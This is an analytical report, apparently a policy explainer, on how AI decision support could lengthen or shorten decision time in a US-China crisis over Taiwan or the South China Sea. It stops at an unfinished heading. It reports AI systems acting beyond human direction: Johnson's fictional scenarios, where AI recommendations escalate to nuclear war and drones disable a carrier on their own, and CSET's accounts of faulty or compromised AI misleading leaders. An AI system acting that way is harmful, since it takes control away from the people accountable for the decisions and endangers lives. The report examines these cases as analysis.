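# AI decision support and decision time in a Taiwan Strait or South China Sea crisis

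## Who decides what, and how fast, in a confrontation at sea

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to combine sensor data, flag threats, nominate targets or propose actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. The armed forces of the United States and China are both adopting such systems, and they could face each other in a confrontation over Taiwan or in the South China Sea. If both sides use AI to see and plan faster, commanders and leaders may get more time to think or less, and having less might make escalation more likely. No such crisis has yet occurred with both sides using these tools, so the evidence about these effects is indirect.

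Admiral Samuel Paparo heads US Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), which would direct American forces in the Taiwan Strait or South China Sea, and he has promised two different benefits from speed. In February 2024, before he took up the post, he told technology companies that machines could do in seconds the analysis that takes people hours or days, and that quick understanding would give the president and Congress the most time to decide, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Constant stare’* (2024). Two years later, Paparo (2026), in *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, told the Senate that in a crisis his forces would "see, understand, decide, and act faster than any adversary to obtain first mover advantage" while limiting the risk of miscalculation. One side might achieve both aims, but it is harder to see how two opposing sides could, because the first mover gains time at the other's expense.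 Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of procurement requests from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and found that it also wants faster decisions, at every level from targeting to strategy.

### The Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea

The Taiwan Strait, about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, separates China's Fujian province from Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that Beijing claims as its territory. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour can cross it there in under nine minutes, and a missile at three times the speed of sound in about two. Taiwan can also hit the Fujian coast with its American-made HIMARS rocket launchers, which have a range of about 300 kilometres, according to gCaptain's *China Stages Record Drills Designed to Encircle Taiwan*.

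Chinese aircraft and ships are often already much closer to Taiwan than the Chinese coast is. Chung reported in the South China Morning Post that a former Taiwanese air force commander had warned that warplanes could reach Taipei within three minutes of crossing the median line, the unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait. That would require supersonic speed, but crossings are routine. On 31 October 2026, at the end of a month without a named Chinese exercise, Taiwan's defence ministry counted 32 aircraft and 26 crossings, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a tracking project at George Mason University. Semafor's *Taiwan announces combat readiness drill*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that five or six Chinese warships are almost always around the island.

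An attack could begin as part of this traffic. In February 2025 Paparo said the time was very close when, on any given day, "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning" (Taipei Times, 2025). In June 2026 Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said warning time was shortening. Some of his forces' drills now assume that a Chinese exercise suddenly becomes an assault, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening*.

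A blockade would develop more slowly and be harder to interpret. In "Justice Mission 2025", an exercise in late December 2025, the PLA set out to practise sealing off the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung, and some of its vessels and aircraft approached the zone that extends 24 nautical miles from Taiwan's coast, according to Dawn's *China launches war games around Taiwan as island vows to defend democracy*. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington (ISW, 2025) judged that in a real blockade the Chinese coast guard would probably stop civilian ships and present this as law enforcement. Chinese coast guard ships have since begun continuous patrols east of Taiwan, starting in June 2026 according to ISW's *The PRC Normalizes “Law Enforcement” East of Taiwan* (2026). A blockade could therefore begin when the crew of a ship that has been in the area for weeks boards a single freighter. Taipei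 and Washington might then have days to respond, but little certainty about what China was doing.

Distances in the South China Sea are longer than in the Taiwan Strait, and the opening moves are likely to be smaller. China claims most of the sea, in dispute with the Philippines and other coastal states, and presses its claim largely with coast guard cutters and the maritime militia, nominally civilian vessels whose crews take direction from the state. Breaking Defense reported that in the months before February 2024, more than a hundred militia vessels gathered in Philippine waters and Chinese coast guard crews fired water cannon at their Filipino counterparts. Chinese ships and fighters also intercept foreign patrols at close range, where one misjudged turn can cause a collision.

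The United States has no treaty that obliges it to defend Taiwan, but its 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty with the Philippines commits each party to act, according to its own constitutional processes, against an armed attack on the other's forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific. Paparo lists nine Philippine sites to which American forces have access. The Philippine and American governments would have to judge whether a ramming that drowns a sailor counts as an armed attack, and better sensors would not settle that question.

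### Three clocks

The crew of a ship or aircraft has seconds to minutes to decide. A ship's crew has so little time partly because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles until they are close. A ship whose antenna stands 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and one at three times the speed of sound in about half a minute. In that time the crew has to judge whether the contact is hostile and, if it is, fire. Paparo calls AI-enabled fire control critical against very fast, manoeuvring weapons, because it can recommend engagements across several layers of defence. Fire control software does not help with the decision crews more often face in the South China Sea, which is whether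 to hold course, give way or turn on the water cannon.

A theatre headquarters, such as INDOPACOM in Hawaii or the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, works in minutes to hours. Its staff decide which contacts to watch, where to send ships and aircraft, and what to recommend to the capital. Much of the AI decision support now in development is for them. INDOPACOM is building AI assistants for its common operating picture, the shared map of who is where. Two larger American efforts also support theatre headquarters: the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program for targeting and command, and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), which is meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. Probasco and colleagues found at least one Chinese request for software to help operational commanders plan. Such tools mainly cut sensor-to-shooter time, from detecting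 a target to firing on it, and the time staff need to prepare a course of action, a military plan that the commander can choose or refuse.

National leaders and their allies have hours to days to decide whether to fight. In that time, the US president has to consult Congress, and Washington has to consult Tokyo, Manila and Taipei. AI influences these leaders mostly indirectly, through the warnings and options that headquarters send up. The PLA has shown interest in more direct use, requesting software to forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Taiwan's leaders would probably have the least time, and they may not have much help from AI. War on the Rocks (2026) describes six barriers to military AI that Taiwanese defence experts see at home, including the lack of a unified framework and of common technical standards.

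The leaders' clock depends on the other two. A decision window is the time left for judgement between receiving usable warning and the last moment at which a response can still take effect. It can be put as a sum:

W = L − S − R

The time leaders have to decide is W = L − S − R, where L is the time from the first visible sign of an attack to the attack itself, S is the time staff need to turn that sign into usable warning, and R is the time forces need to carry out a response. Suppose, with invented figures, that L is 72 hours, S is 12 and R is 36. Leaders then have 24 hours to decide. Software that cuts S to 2 hours gives them 34. If the attacker also uses software to prepare faster, and L falls to 48 hours, they have 10.

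### A group of ships leaves port

Military writers often describe the process from first sighting to response as a loop of four steps devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act. The side that completes the loop sooner can act while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has changed. Dividing the process into seven stages makes it easier to see where software is used.

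Suppose a dozen large ships leave several ports in Fujian overnight, unannounced. In the first stage, detection, a satellite or drone records the movement, and image-recognition software picks the ships out from ordinary traffic. Fusion then combines the images with radar tracks, radio intercepts and the position signals that merchant ships broadcast, so that staff see twelve ships instead of thirty separate reports. At identification, six of the ships turn out to be roll-on, roll-off ferries and six deck cargo ships. Both types have ordinary commercial uses, but ISW's *China & Taiwan Update, November 25, 2025* (2025) reports that six of each took part in Chinese landing exercises in the summer of 2025. Satellite images showed the cargo ships unloading vehicles directly onto a beach. AI can save a great deal of time in these three stages, which consist largely of sorting data.

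Interpretation is harder to speed up. Staff have to judge whether the ships are there for an exercise, a political signal, a blockade or a landing. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore graduate school RSIS, Dennis Phua argues that software can classify patterns and generate options in seconds, but people must still weigh intentions and competing explanations. He gives no measurements, but events a few months later fit his argument well.

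In early November 2026 China's navy and coast guard massed more than 100 vessels in the region without announcing an exercise, according to a Taiwanese security official in Reuters' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*. Taiwan's national security chief posted the ships' positions online, but their purpose was harder to establish. The official thought Beijing was rehearsing a blockade and wider operations across the western Pacific, while Beijing said its aircraft carrier was on routine exercises. The Global Times editorial *PLA's 'silent drills' around Taiwan region?* (2026) told Taipei to stop poring over maps.

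American analysts did not agree either. 洪 (2026), in *美智庫示警：解放軍動員三大戰區模擬孤立台灣*, summarised a report by the Institute for the Study of War and the American Enterprise Institute, which described a probable exercise in isolating Taiwan. Its analysts added that China might want to give others less time to notice real preparations. On 23 November, Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, judged that several overlapping operations were more likely than a single coordinated exercise. Governments with secret intelligence may have known more, but outside observers had watched the ships for weeks and still could not establish their purpose.

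In the twelve-ship example, the next stage is drafting possible responses, which software can help staff do. These might include shadowing the ships, dispersing aircraft, moving missile launchers or waiting. Paparo says INDOPACOM has also included diplomatic and economic measures in its major plans, so the options need not be purely military. People decide which option to approve, and how senior they must be depends on the option. A theatre commander might send a destroyer to follow the ships, but the president would decide whether to fire on them first.

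When a force acts, its staff use software again for routing, supply and fire control, and the other side can detect what the force does. Connell reported that the US Marine Corps planned to take anti-ship missiles with a range of about 185 kilometres to the Japanese island of Yonaguni, about 110 kilometres from Taiwan, for an exercise in October 2026. In a quiet month that deployment is training, but with twelve unexplained ships at sea, Chinese staff could take the same launchers for the start of an intervention. The RSIS commentary warns that a precaution can become part of the crisis in this way.

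### Errors at the screen and between states

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or its silence, when the available evidence should have led to another judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the software might give no alert about the ferries because they sail every day, and the watch officer looks no further. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice. The software might label the ferries an assault group, and the officer passes the label on despite photographs of holiday traffic on the decks. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's advice that was correct or more reliable than their own judgement. For example, an officer might dismiss a true alarm because last week's was false.

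Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. It weakens when each side fears that the other could find and destroy its ships and launchers before it can use them. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not realize that the other will see the act as escalatory. The Yonaguni launchers could cause it even if every machine worked properly and every officer obeyed orders.

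Pre-delegation means giving lower commanders or machines advance authority to act without asking again. It becomes more attractive as warning time shrinks. *Questions surround Taiwan's decentralised military model*, an undated press article, reports that Taiwan's defence ministry told legislators that constant Chinese drills had left the island less time to respond and raised the risk of a sudden strike on its command systems. Pre-delegation saves the time needed for approval, but leaders must grant the authority before they know the facts of the case.

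### The argument in four steps

The fear that AI will make war more likely by leaving less time to think depends on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **AI tools speed up military work.** The relevant evidence is how long staff take over a task with and without the tool, and how many mistakes they make.
2. **The time saved goes into tempo and not into deliberation.** A headquarters that prepares a target list in one hour instead of ten could spend the other nine checking it, or it could start on the next list. Measurements of speed alone cannot show which it would do.
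3. **Leaders' decision windows shrink.** Quicker staff work on one's own side lengthens the window, other things being equal. For the window to shrink, the opponent's speed has to take away more time than one's own tools save.
4. **Escalation becomes more likely.** Leaders in a hurry may strike early for fear of losing the chance. They may also refuse to act on a warning that they have had no time to check.

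## The theoretical case that AI shortens decision time, and the case that it does not

The subtraction that gave national leaders their decision window works equally well for a ship's captain or a theatre headquarters. With new letters it reads:

D = W − P − X

D is the decision window, W is now the warning time before the adversary's action takes effect, P is the staff's processing time, and X is the time needed to carry out a response. When D is negative, the response comes too late even if the commander decides at once.

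Suppose the headquarters of an island air base gets the first sign of a missile strike 60 minutes before impact. Staff need 30 minutes to process the warning, and crews need 15 to get their aircraft into the air. The table shows how AI might change this calculation. All the figures are invented.

| Who has AI | W (minutes) | P (minutes) | X (minutes) | D (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
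| Only one's own side | 60 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Both sides | 25 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Only the adversary | 25 | 30 | 15 | −20 |

With AI on both sides, the commander has 5 minutes to decide instead of 15, although the staff work six times as fast. The staff's software saves 25 minutes, but the adversary's software shortens W by 35. Theory alone does not determine which effect will be larger in practice. If the adversary's software cut W only to 45 minutes, the commander would have 25 minutes, more than before either side had AI. At a W of 35 minutes, the commander would have the same 15 minutes as before.

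Physical work limits how much time AI can save either side. An attacker with AI can choose targets and write orders faster, which matters most when the missiles are already on their launchers. Software can do little to speed up loading ferries and sailing them across the strait. For the defender, P cannot fall below zero, so with W at 25 and X at 15, the commander never gets more than 10 minutes unless the crews also become faster.

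If the same figures apply to the opponent, each side has a reason to adopt AI whatever the other does. AI raises the time a side has from 15 minutes to 40 if its opponent lacks AI, and from −20 to 5 if its opponent has it. But when both adopt it, each has 5 minutes instead of the 15 it had when neither did. With these figures, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma, and a side that gave up its software alone would be worse off.

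A commander with −20 minutes to decide has a few options, all risky. Acting on the raw warning, without the 30 minutes of processing, raises D to 10 minutes. Pre-delegation helps if much of the 30 minutes is spent passing reports up to headquarters, because a local crew with authority to act need not wait for that. The commander could also strike first, before any warning arrives.

### Fear of being struck first

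In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how faster conventional war could push states towards pre-delegation and towards launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack but before anything has landed. Leaders may fear losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Time pressure also makes people rely more on quick, intuitive judgement (Daniel Kahneman's "System 1") and less on slow reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note from HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, likewise warns that AI can leave people less time to deliberate, and that drones or targeting software may mistake routine actions for hostile ones.

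A hurried leader still needs a reason to attack. *Electronic Warfare and Crisis Stability in the US-China Gray-Zone Competition* (Lin, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's account of crisis stability. A small calculation shows how the fear of being struck first can lead to war. Let F be a country's losses in a war if it strikes first, S its losses if it is struck first, and p the probability that the opponent is about to attack. Striking brings a certain loss of F, while waiting brings an expected loss of p × S, so striking looks better once p exceeds F/S.

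If F is 60 and S is 100, in invented units, leaders would have to think an attack more than 60% likely before striking seemed the better choice. If AI-assisted targeting let whoever moves first destroy most of the other side's missile launchers, ships and satellites, S might rise to 150 and F fall to 30. Striking would then seem the better choice once leaders thought an attack more than 20% likely.

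Lin discusses Schelling alongside the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued in 1989 that stability depends on whether leaders believe war has become inevitable, a belief represented by p in the calculation. While leaders think restraint can still prevent a war, p stays low, and even a large advantage in striking first may not tempt them. A short decision window leaves less time to find out whether p is 5% or 50%, though it doesn't change F or S.

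The danger would be greatest if leaders feared losing their nuclear weapons. A country deters nuclear attack with second-strike forces, weapons that would survive an attack and could retaliate. Many of these are missiles on trucks or in submarines, which are safe as long as nobody can find them. Horowitz describes how software could combine drone footage and other sensor data to track the trucks almost in real time, and how sensors in narrow straits could give early warning of passing submarines. A country that believed its weapons were being tracked might feel pressure to fire them before they were destroyed.

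This fear can arise even in a conventional war when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a problem known as entanglement. An attack meant only for the conventional forces can then also put the nuclear ones at risk. If the United States struck a radar or communications centre to protect ships near Taiwan, Chinese leaders with five minutes to decide could mistake the strike for the start of an attack on their nuclear deterrent.

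Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that AI will make nuclear forces so easy to find and destroy. An attacker who locates a truck must send its position to a weapon, and by the time the weapon arrives the truck has moved. The attacker would have to track and hit every truck at once, across a large country, while the crews tried to hide. Underwater drones are small and short of power, and communication under water is difficult. He concludes that the more confidence a nuclear state has in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. In a crisis, however, Chinese leaders would act on their own estimate of what American sensors can do, and that estimate could be too high.

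### Corrupted data

In the model so far, the warning is true. But an opponent can jam a signal by drowning it out with a stronger one, or spoof it by sending a false signal that receivers take for the real one. Lin, a master's student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, examines what jamming and spoofing might do in a quarantine of Taiwan, in which China's coast guard controls traffic to the island in the name of law enforcement.

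In the weeks before the announcement, short disturbances in satellite navigation, which look much like the effects of space weather, affect 2% to 10% of the aircraft over Taiwanese cities. Once the quarantine begins, the positions shown on merchant ships' navigation systems drift, and Chinese crews cite the danger of collision when turning the ships away from port. Later the PLA jams GPS over Taiwan and dazzles commercial observation satellites with lasers.

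Each disturbance raises P, because staff have to find out whether a fault, the weather or an attack caused it. If those checks add 10 minutes when both sides have AI, D falls from 5 to −5. Lin argues that a crisis can become unstable in this way even if neither side wants to strike first, because each round of interference and repair leaves less time between action and response. She offers the scenario as a warning rather than a prediction, and does not model decisions in Washington in detail. The scenario provides a plausible mechanism but does not show how much delay interference would actually cause.

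Bad data can also come from the AI itself. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, traces three routes from a technical failure to escalation:

- **Accidental escalation.** One side uses AI in an attack or interferes with the other's AI, and systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
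- **Inadvertent escalation.** A system that is insecure, poorly trained or wrong for the task gives leaders false information, and they act on it.
- **Deliberate escalation.** Leaders discover that an opponent has compromised one of their AI systems. They no longer know whether vital forces will work or survive, and if war seems imminent they may decide to use them while they can.

None of these requires a short decision window. A false picture can mislead a commander who has 40 minutes, though the staff then have a better chance of finding the fault. Deliberate escalation fits the calculation of F and S more closely, because leaders who discover the breach expect to lose more by waiting, so S rises and a weaker suspicion can make them strike. CSET sees a dilemma in this, because leaders adopt AI to reduce uncertainty but then face a new uncertainty about when it will fail. It advises giving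 AI narrow questions and leaving judgements about an adversary's intent to people.

### Precautions that the other side can see

Even an accurate warning can cause trouble if it arrives long before anyone understands it. Phua observes in an RSIS commentary that leaders need less confidence to respond to a movement than to explain it. They may think that doing nothing is riskier than taking a limited precaution, so they raise readiness or send more reconnaissance aircraft while their analysts are still arguing about what the movement means. The opponent may interpret the extra reconnaissance as a search for targets and talks among allies as the formation of a coalition.

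In the model, a precaution taken by one side gives the other side its first warning. When a commander disperses aircraft ten minutes after an alarm, the opposing headquarters begins its own decision period, with its own W, P and X. Faster processing makes this more likely because the commander can act sooner.

Phua proposes that leaders ask four things before acting on a warning from AI: whether others can see the response, whether it can be reversed if the assessment changes, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off options before they understand what is happening. Asking for another satellite image raises no problem on any of the four. Moving missile launchers to a forward island is reversible, but the other side can see it. Some quiet steps add time. If crews fuel their aircraft inside the shelters and so cut X from 15 minutes to 8, the commander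 gains 7 minutes and the opponent sees little. Phua does not recommend waiting in every case, and accepts that delay can be dangerous and that faster warning can strengthen deterrence.

### Two fictional wars over Taiwan

*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) illustrates several of these mechanisms with two stories. The paradox is the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war and thereby make smaller conflicts more likely. Johnson argues that AI makes these smaller conflicts more likely to get out of control because it leaves less time to deliberate.

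The first story, a "flash war" in 2030, begins at 06:30 on a June morning, when a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel and sinks it. Fake videos and cyberattacks follow. By 07:15 China's automated logistics systems have started up, and its mobile nuclear launchers are moving suspiciously. At 07:20 an American AI system, built to help with tasks such as logistics and energy, recommends a show of force. The White House sends an uncrewed bomber over the strait at 07:25. A Chinese system then detects more traffic on American command networks, raises its estimate of the threat and at 07:45 recommends a conventional strike on targets such as Guam. Chinese military leaders approve it at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response, and millions die in the exchange that follows.

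The story takes 85 minutes to go from the collision to the nuclear recommendation. Its leaders take five minutes to decide on the bomber flight and five on the strike, but nothing forces that pace at 07:25. No missile is in the air, and the White House could have waited for another report without losing a base. The story therefore assumes that time saved goes into tempo, and it illustrates that claim without giving evidence for it. Johnson mentions in a footnote the other possibility, that commanders could gain time for deliberation and avert the war.

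In the second story, China invades Taiwan. Chinese drones, out of contact with their controllers, attack and disable an American aircraft carrier. The Pentagon sends a B-21 bomber and a group of drones to attack the Yulin naval base on Hainan, home of China's nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing interprets this as an attempt to destroy its sea-based nuclear deterrent. It strikes American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the ocean off Hawaii to damage electronics. AI matters here mainly because the drones attack the carrier without human direction. The misunderstanding at Yulin comes from entanglement, and an ordinary bomber with a human crew could also have caused it.

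Johnson writes that his scenarios should illustrate and test assumptions, not predict or prove anything. He says a good scenario includes falsifiable hypotheses, yet admits that the method relies on unfalsifiable ones. In his conclusion, he nevertheless claims support for the view that small conflicts carry an inherent risk of nuclear escalation. A scenario can show that a chain of events is conceivable and which links it needs. Researchers can then check those links elsewhere, for instance by measuring how long officials spend considering an AI recommendation. Because the author chooses how the scenario ends, it cannot show how often the chain would occur.

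### How AI could leave leaders more time

The most direct reply to the worry that AI will rush decisions is that leaders can use the time it saves to think. Horowitz notes that detecting a missile launch faster could "buy back time" for the person who has to respond and allow more deliberate reasoning. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, includes giving leaders more decision time in its list of AI uses that could reduce nuclear risk. It puts analysis, planning and decision support in a separate group, where the effect depends on who uses AI, how and for what purpose.

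In the model, a commander's own software still adds 25 minutes when the opponent already has AI, raising the figure from −20 to 5. Someone who compares those two rows of the table will call AI stabilising, while someone who compares 15 with 5 will call it destabilising. Both have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether the realistic alternative is that only the opponent has AI or that neither side does.

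Better surveillance can also lengthen W and lower p. If software detects preparations 25 minutes earlier, a commander who would have had 5 minutes has 30. To see how p can fall, suppose China masses ships to frighten Taipei, and satellite images show that nobody has loaded ammunition. Leaders who can see that this is a bluff have less reason to strike or to give in. But a sensor network good enough to settle such questions can also find missile launchers, so it can reassure its owner while alarming the other side.

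Horowitz points out that militaries want systems that work, test them before use and like to control their most destructive weapons. Many predictions of disaster also assume that leaders will give up this control, even though they would rather keep it. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control over such weapons. These commitments make it less likely that software alone would start a nuclear war, but they do not cover the conventional decisions that would come first in a crisis over Taiwan.

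Some analysts expect AI to slow leaders down. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) reached this view in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* after a workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. AI sorts data but also produces more, which somebody has to weigh and authenticate. Leaders want to know why a system recommends an option before they trust it, and will compare its advice with their own experts' advice. They also have to work out whether the adversary's moves come from a person, a machine or a malfunctioning machine. A fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest could take time to disprove and leave the public demanding action even afterwards.

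Suppose that software cuts sorting to 5 minutes but staff then spend 20 checking the result. P is 25 minutes, only slightly less than the original 30. With an hour's warning, D is 20, so the commander has lost nothing and may understand the situation better. With 25 minutes' warning, D is −15. Slow, careful use of AI is therefore reassuring in a crisis that develops slowly but dangerous in a sudden attack. Chivvis and Kavanagh write that a government that takes longer may lose the initiative but may also consider options that a group in a hurry would have missed.

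Political decisions may take days whatever software the staff use. In a blockade, again with invented figures, W might be 240 hours, P 12 and X 72. Leaders would then have 156 hours to decide. If AI on both sides cuts P to 2 hours and W to 216, they have 142. Losing 14 hours is unlikely to determine whether there is war. On this view, shorter decision time is dangerous mostly in missile attacks and in encounters between ships or aircraft, where minutes matter.

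Two things could weaken that reassurance. While a cabinet is still debating, local commanders may act quickly and change what it is debating. AI may also affect the cabinet's own decisions. *Computer says, “war”? (2026)* argues that existing systems are already beginning to influence states' decisions on whether and when to wage war. The paper describes this influence as nascent, so for now it is a reason to keep testing the assumption that political decisions stay slow, but does not refute it.

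### What a second look is worth

The value of extra minutes depends on how often an alarm is wrong. Suppose a headquarters receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 (1%) concern a real attack, and an AI detector examines each one. If the detector is 95% sensitive, it raises the alarm for 95 of those 100. If it is also 95% specific, it correctly clears 95% of the other 9,900 and raises false alarms for the remaining 495. Of the 590 alarms, 95 are right, or about 16%.

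The probability is only 16% because real attacks are so rare among the alerts that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. A leader who mistakes the detector's 95% for the probability of an attack would strike under either of the thresholds worked out above, 60% or 20%, when knowing the actual probability would have led them to wait.

Suppose a second detector with the same accuracy but different sensors examines the 590 alarms. It confirms about 90 of the 95 real attacks and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so a confirmed alarm is right about 78% of the time. The second check prevents about 470 needless responses and misses about 5 more attacks. It does not always calm people down, since 78% is above both thresholds, but leaders who act on a confirmed alarm are much more likely to be facing a real attack.

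Most of this gain disappears if both detectors share a weakness. Suppose half of the false alarms come from a spoofed signal that deceives both. The second detector then confirms about 260 false alarms along with the 90 real attacks, so only about 26% of confirmed alarms are real. An officer who checks the alarm on a screen fed by the same data adds little assurance. Missile-warning software may have a similar shared weakness because, as Horowitz notes, developers have no large record of real nuclear attacks and must train it on simulated ones.

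The assumed 1% chance of a real attack affects the result as much as the detector's accuracy does. If other intelligence had already led leaders to put that chance at one in five, a single alarm would be right about 83% of the time. In a tense week, the one-in-five estimate might be reasonable, or it might come from fear. The false alarms of 1983 and 1995, in which Soviet and then Russian warning systems reported possible missile attacks, ended without a counterattack partly because people judged an attack unlikely or waited for more information.

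If a second look takes 10 minutes, it fits into a window of 15 or 40 minutes but not one of 5, so in the table it is possible when neither side has AI and impossible when both do. The commander with 5 minutes can still choose a response that suits a 16% chance of attack, such as fuelling aircraft under cover, whereas launching missiles on the same alarm would be a mistake about five times out of six.

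## What US systems have done in use

The worked example used invented figures, assuming that software cuts staff work from 30 minutes to 5. These can now be compared with a record of actual use. American forces have used AI to find targets since Project Maven began in 2017, and they used it in a large air campaign against Iran in 2026. Most of the numbers in that record come from officials or from companies that sell the software, and the Pentagon has withheld its inquiry into the campaign's worst known targeting error.

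### From drone video to a command system

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017, partly because he was worried about China's progress in military AI. The project started with drone video, since American drones recorded far more of it than analysts could watch. Engineers trained image-recognition software to pick out objects such as vehicles, using images that staff had labelled by hand, 150,000 of them by December. After employees protested, Google let its contract on the project lapse, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over.

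In the following years developers added satellite and radar images, intercepted communications, and the positions and supplies of friendly units. The Maven Smart System brings these together on one screen. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the rise to the war with Iran. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the system a program of record, with a lasting place in the budget, by the end of September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent 2026) reports that Marine Corps units at every level have been able to get accounts since 1 October.

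The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Staff save time when they no longer have to copy information between programs, but they may have fewer separate records to check a target against.

Developers have recently extended Maven from detecting objects to writing reports about them. In September 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of the programme, said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". If the agency keeps to that plan, the officer who has to act on a report may be the first person to assess it.

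### What an operator sees

If a satellite photographs a missile launcher on a coastal road, Maven combines the image with other reports from the same area and shows them on a map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around the launcher to mark it as a possible target. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and places that crews must not strike. The operator can open the drone video, radar track or intercepted signal behind a detection and check whether the sources agree.

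An operator who thinks the launcher is a valid target nominates it, which adds it to a list. Other staff approve or reject the entries and rank them by priority. The software then compares the distance, weapons and flying time of the units that could attack. In the Iran campaign it was also used to draft courses of action covering the direction of attack and the munitions, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which draws on a talk Stanley gave in March 2026. Stanley said choosing a target takes three clicks. Once an authorized person approves the strike, the system can send the order directly to the unit's fire control software.

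People therefore make every decision in this sequence, but how much they add depends on how closely they look at what the software suggests. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson described a targeting officer who quickly approved one software suggestion after another, saying "Accept" each time. He told her he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

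The risk of deciding in 45 seconds depends on how often the software's suggestions are wrong. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a translation of a March 2026 Military Times article by the Argentine defence university UNDEF. In 2024, Manson reported the same percentages for recognising tanks, so they describe an older version of the software. The newer version may do better. If the figures still held, an officer who accepted every suggestion would make more mistakes than an analyst working without the software.

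### Linking the services, and the tools for the Pacific

Maven is becoming the centre of CJADC2. The services bought their networks separately, and many of the networks use different data formats. A Navy ship may be best placed to hit a target that an Air Force aircraft has found, but have no direct way to receive the target's location. Maven's developers convert data from these networks into a common set of objects, such as ships, units and targets, that other programs can use.

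The Pentagon announced in February 2024 that it had a first working version of CJADC2. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the services' investments or measure progress towards the overall goal, and was not systematically sharing lessons from its experiments. The Pentagon therefore could not show how much closer it had come to linking its forces, or how much time the links had saved. This may have changed as Maven has grown since then, but the number of user accounts does not measure progress in linking forces or time saved.

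INDOPACOM worked with Pentagon researchers on a tool of its own, the Joint Fires Network, which gives ships, aircraft and ground launchers the same target data and helps staff match targets to weapons. Crews used it in the Valiant Shield exercise in the Pacific in June 2024. In the earlier model's terms, such a network cuts the time needed both to prepare a response and to carry it out, because launcher crews do not have to wait for someone to pass on the coordinates.

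In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose Scale AI to build a planning tool called Thunderforge, first for INDOPACOM and European Command. Thunderforge uses AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves, to draft plans and simulate them. Two Scale AI employees, Tadross and Jonker, wrote in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (January 2026) that agents would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a course of action. They named China as the opponent and compared the advantage to making three chess moves for each one the other player makes.

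Tadross and Jonker want commanders to use the time saved to act more often than the enemy. Staffs could also use overnight simulations to deliberate, since testing a plan a thousand times may reveal a flaw that would have led to disaster. But the simulations are only as good as their assumptions about how Chinese commanders would respond, and those assumptions are the hardest part to check.

The newest project, Agent Network, is meant to support commanders' decisions more directly. The Pentagon launched it on 25 June 2026 with three regional commands, including U.S. Pacific Command (the current name of INDOPACOM) (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*). The agents are meant to scan intelligence systems continuously and give commanders structured options within seconds (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*),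 but no test of that speed has been published yet. The first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting. Officials promise rigorous testing and say people will keep authority over targets, but *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

### Where the speed claims come from

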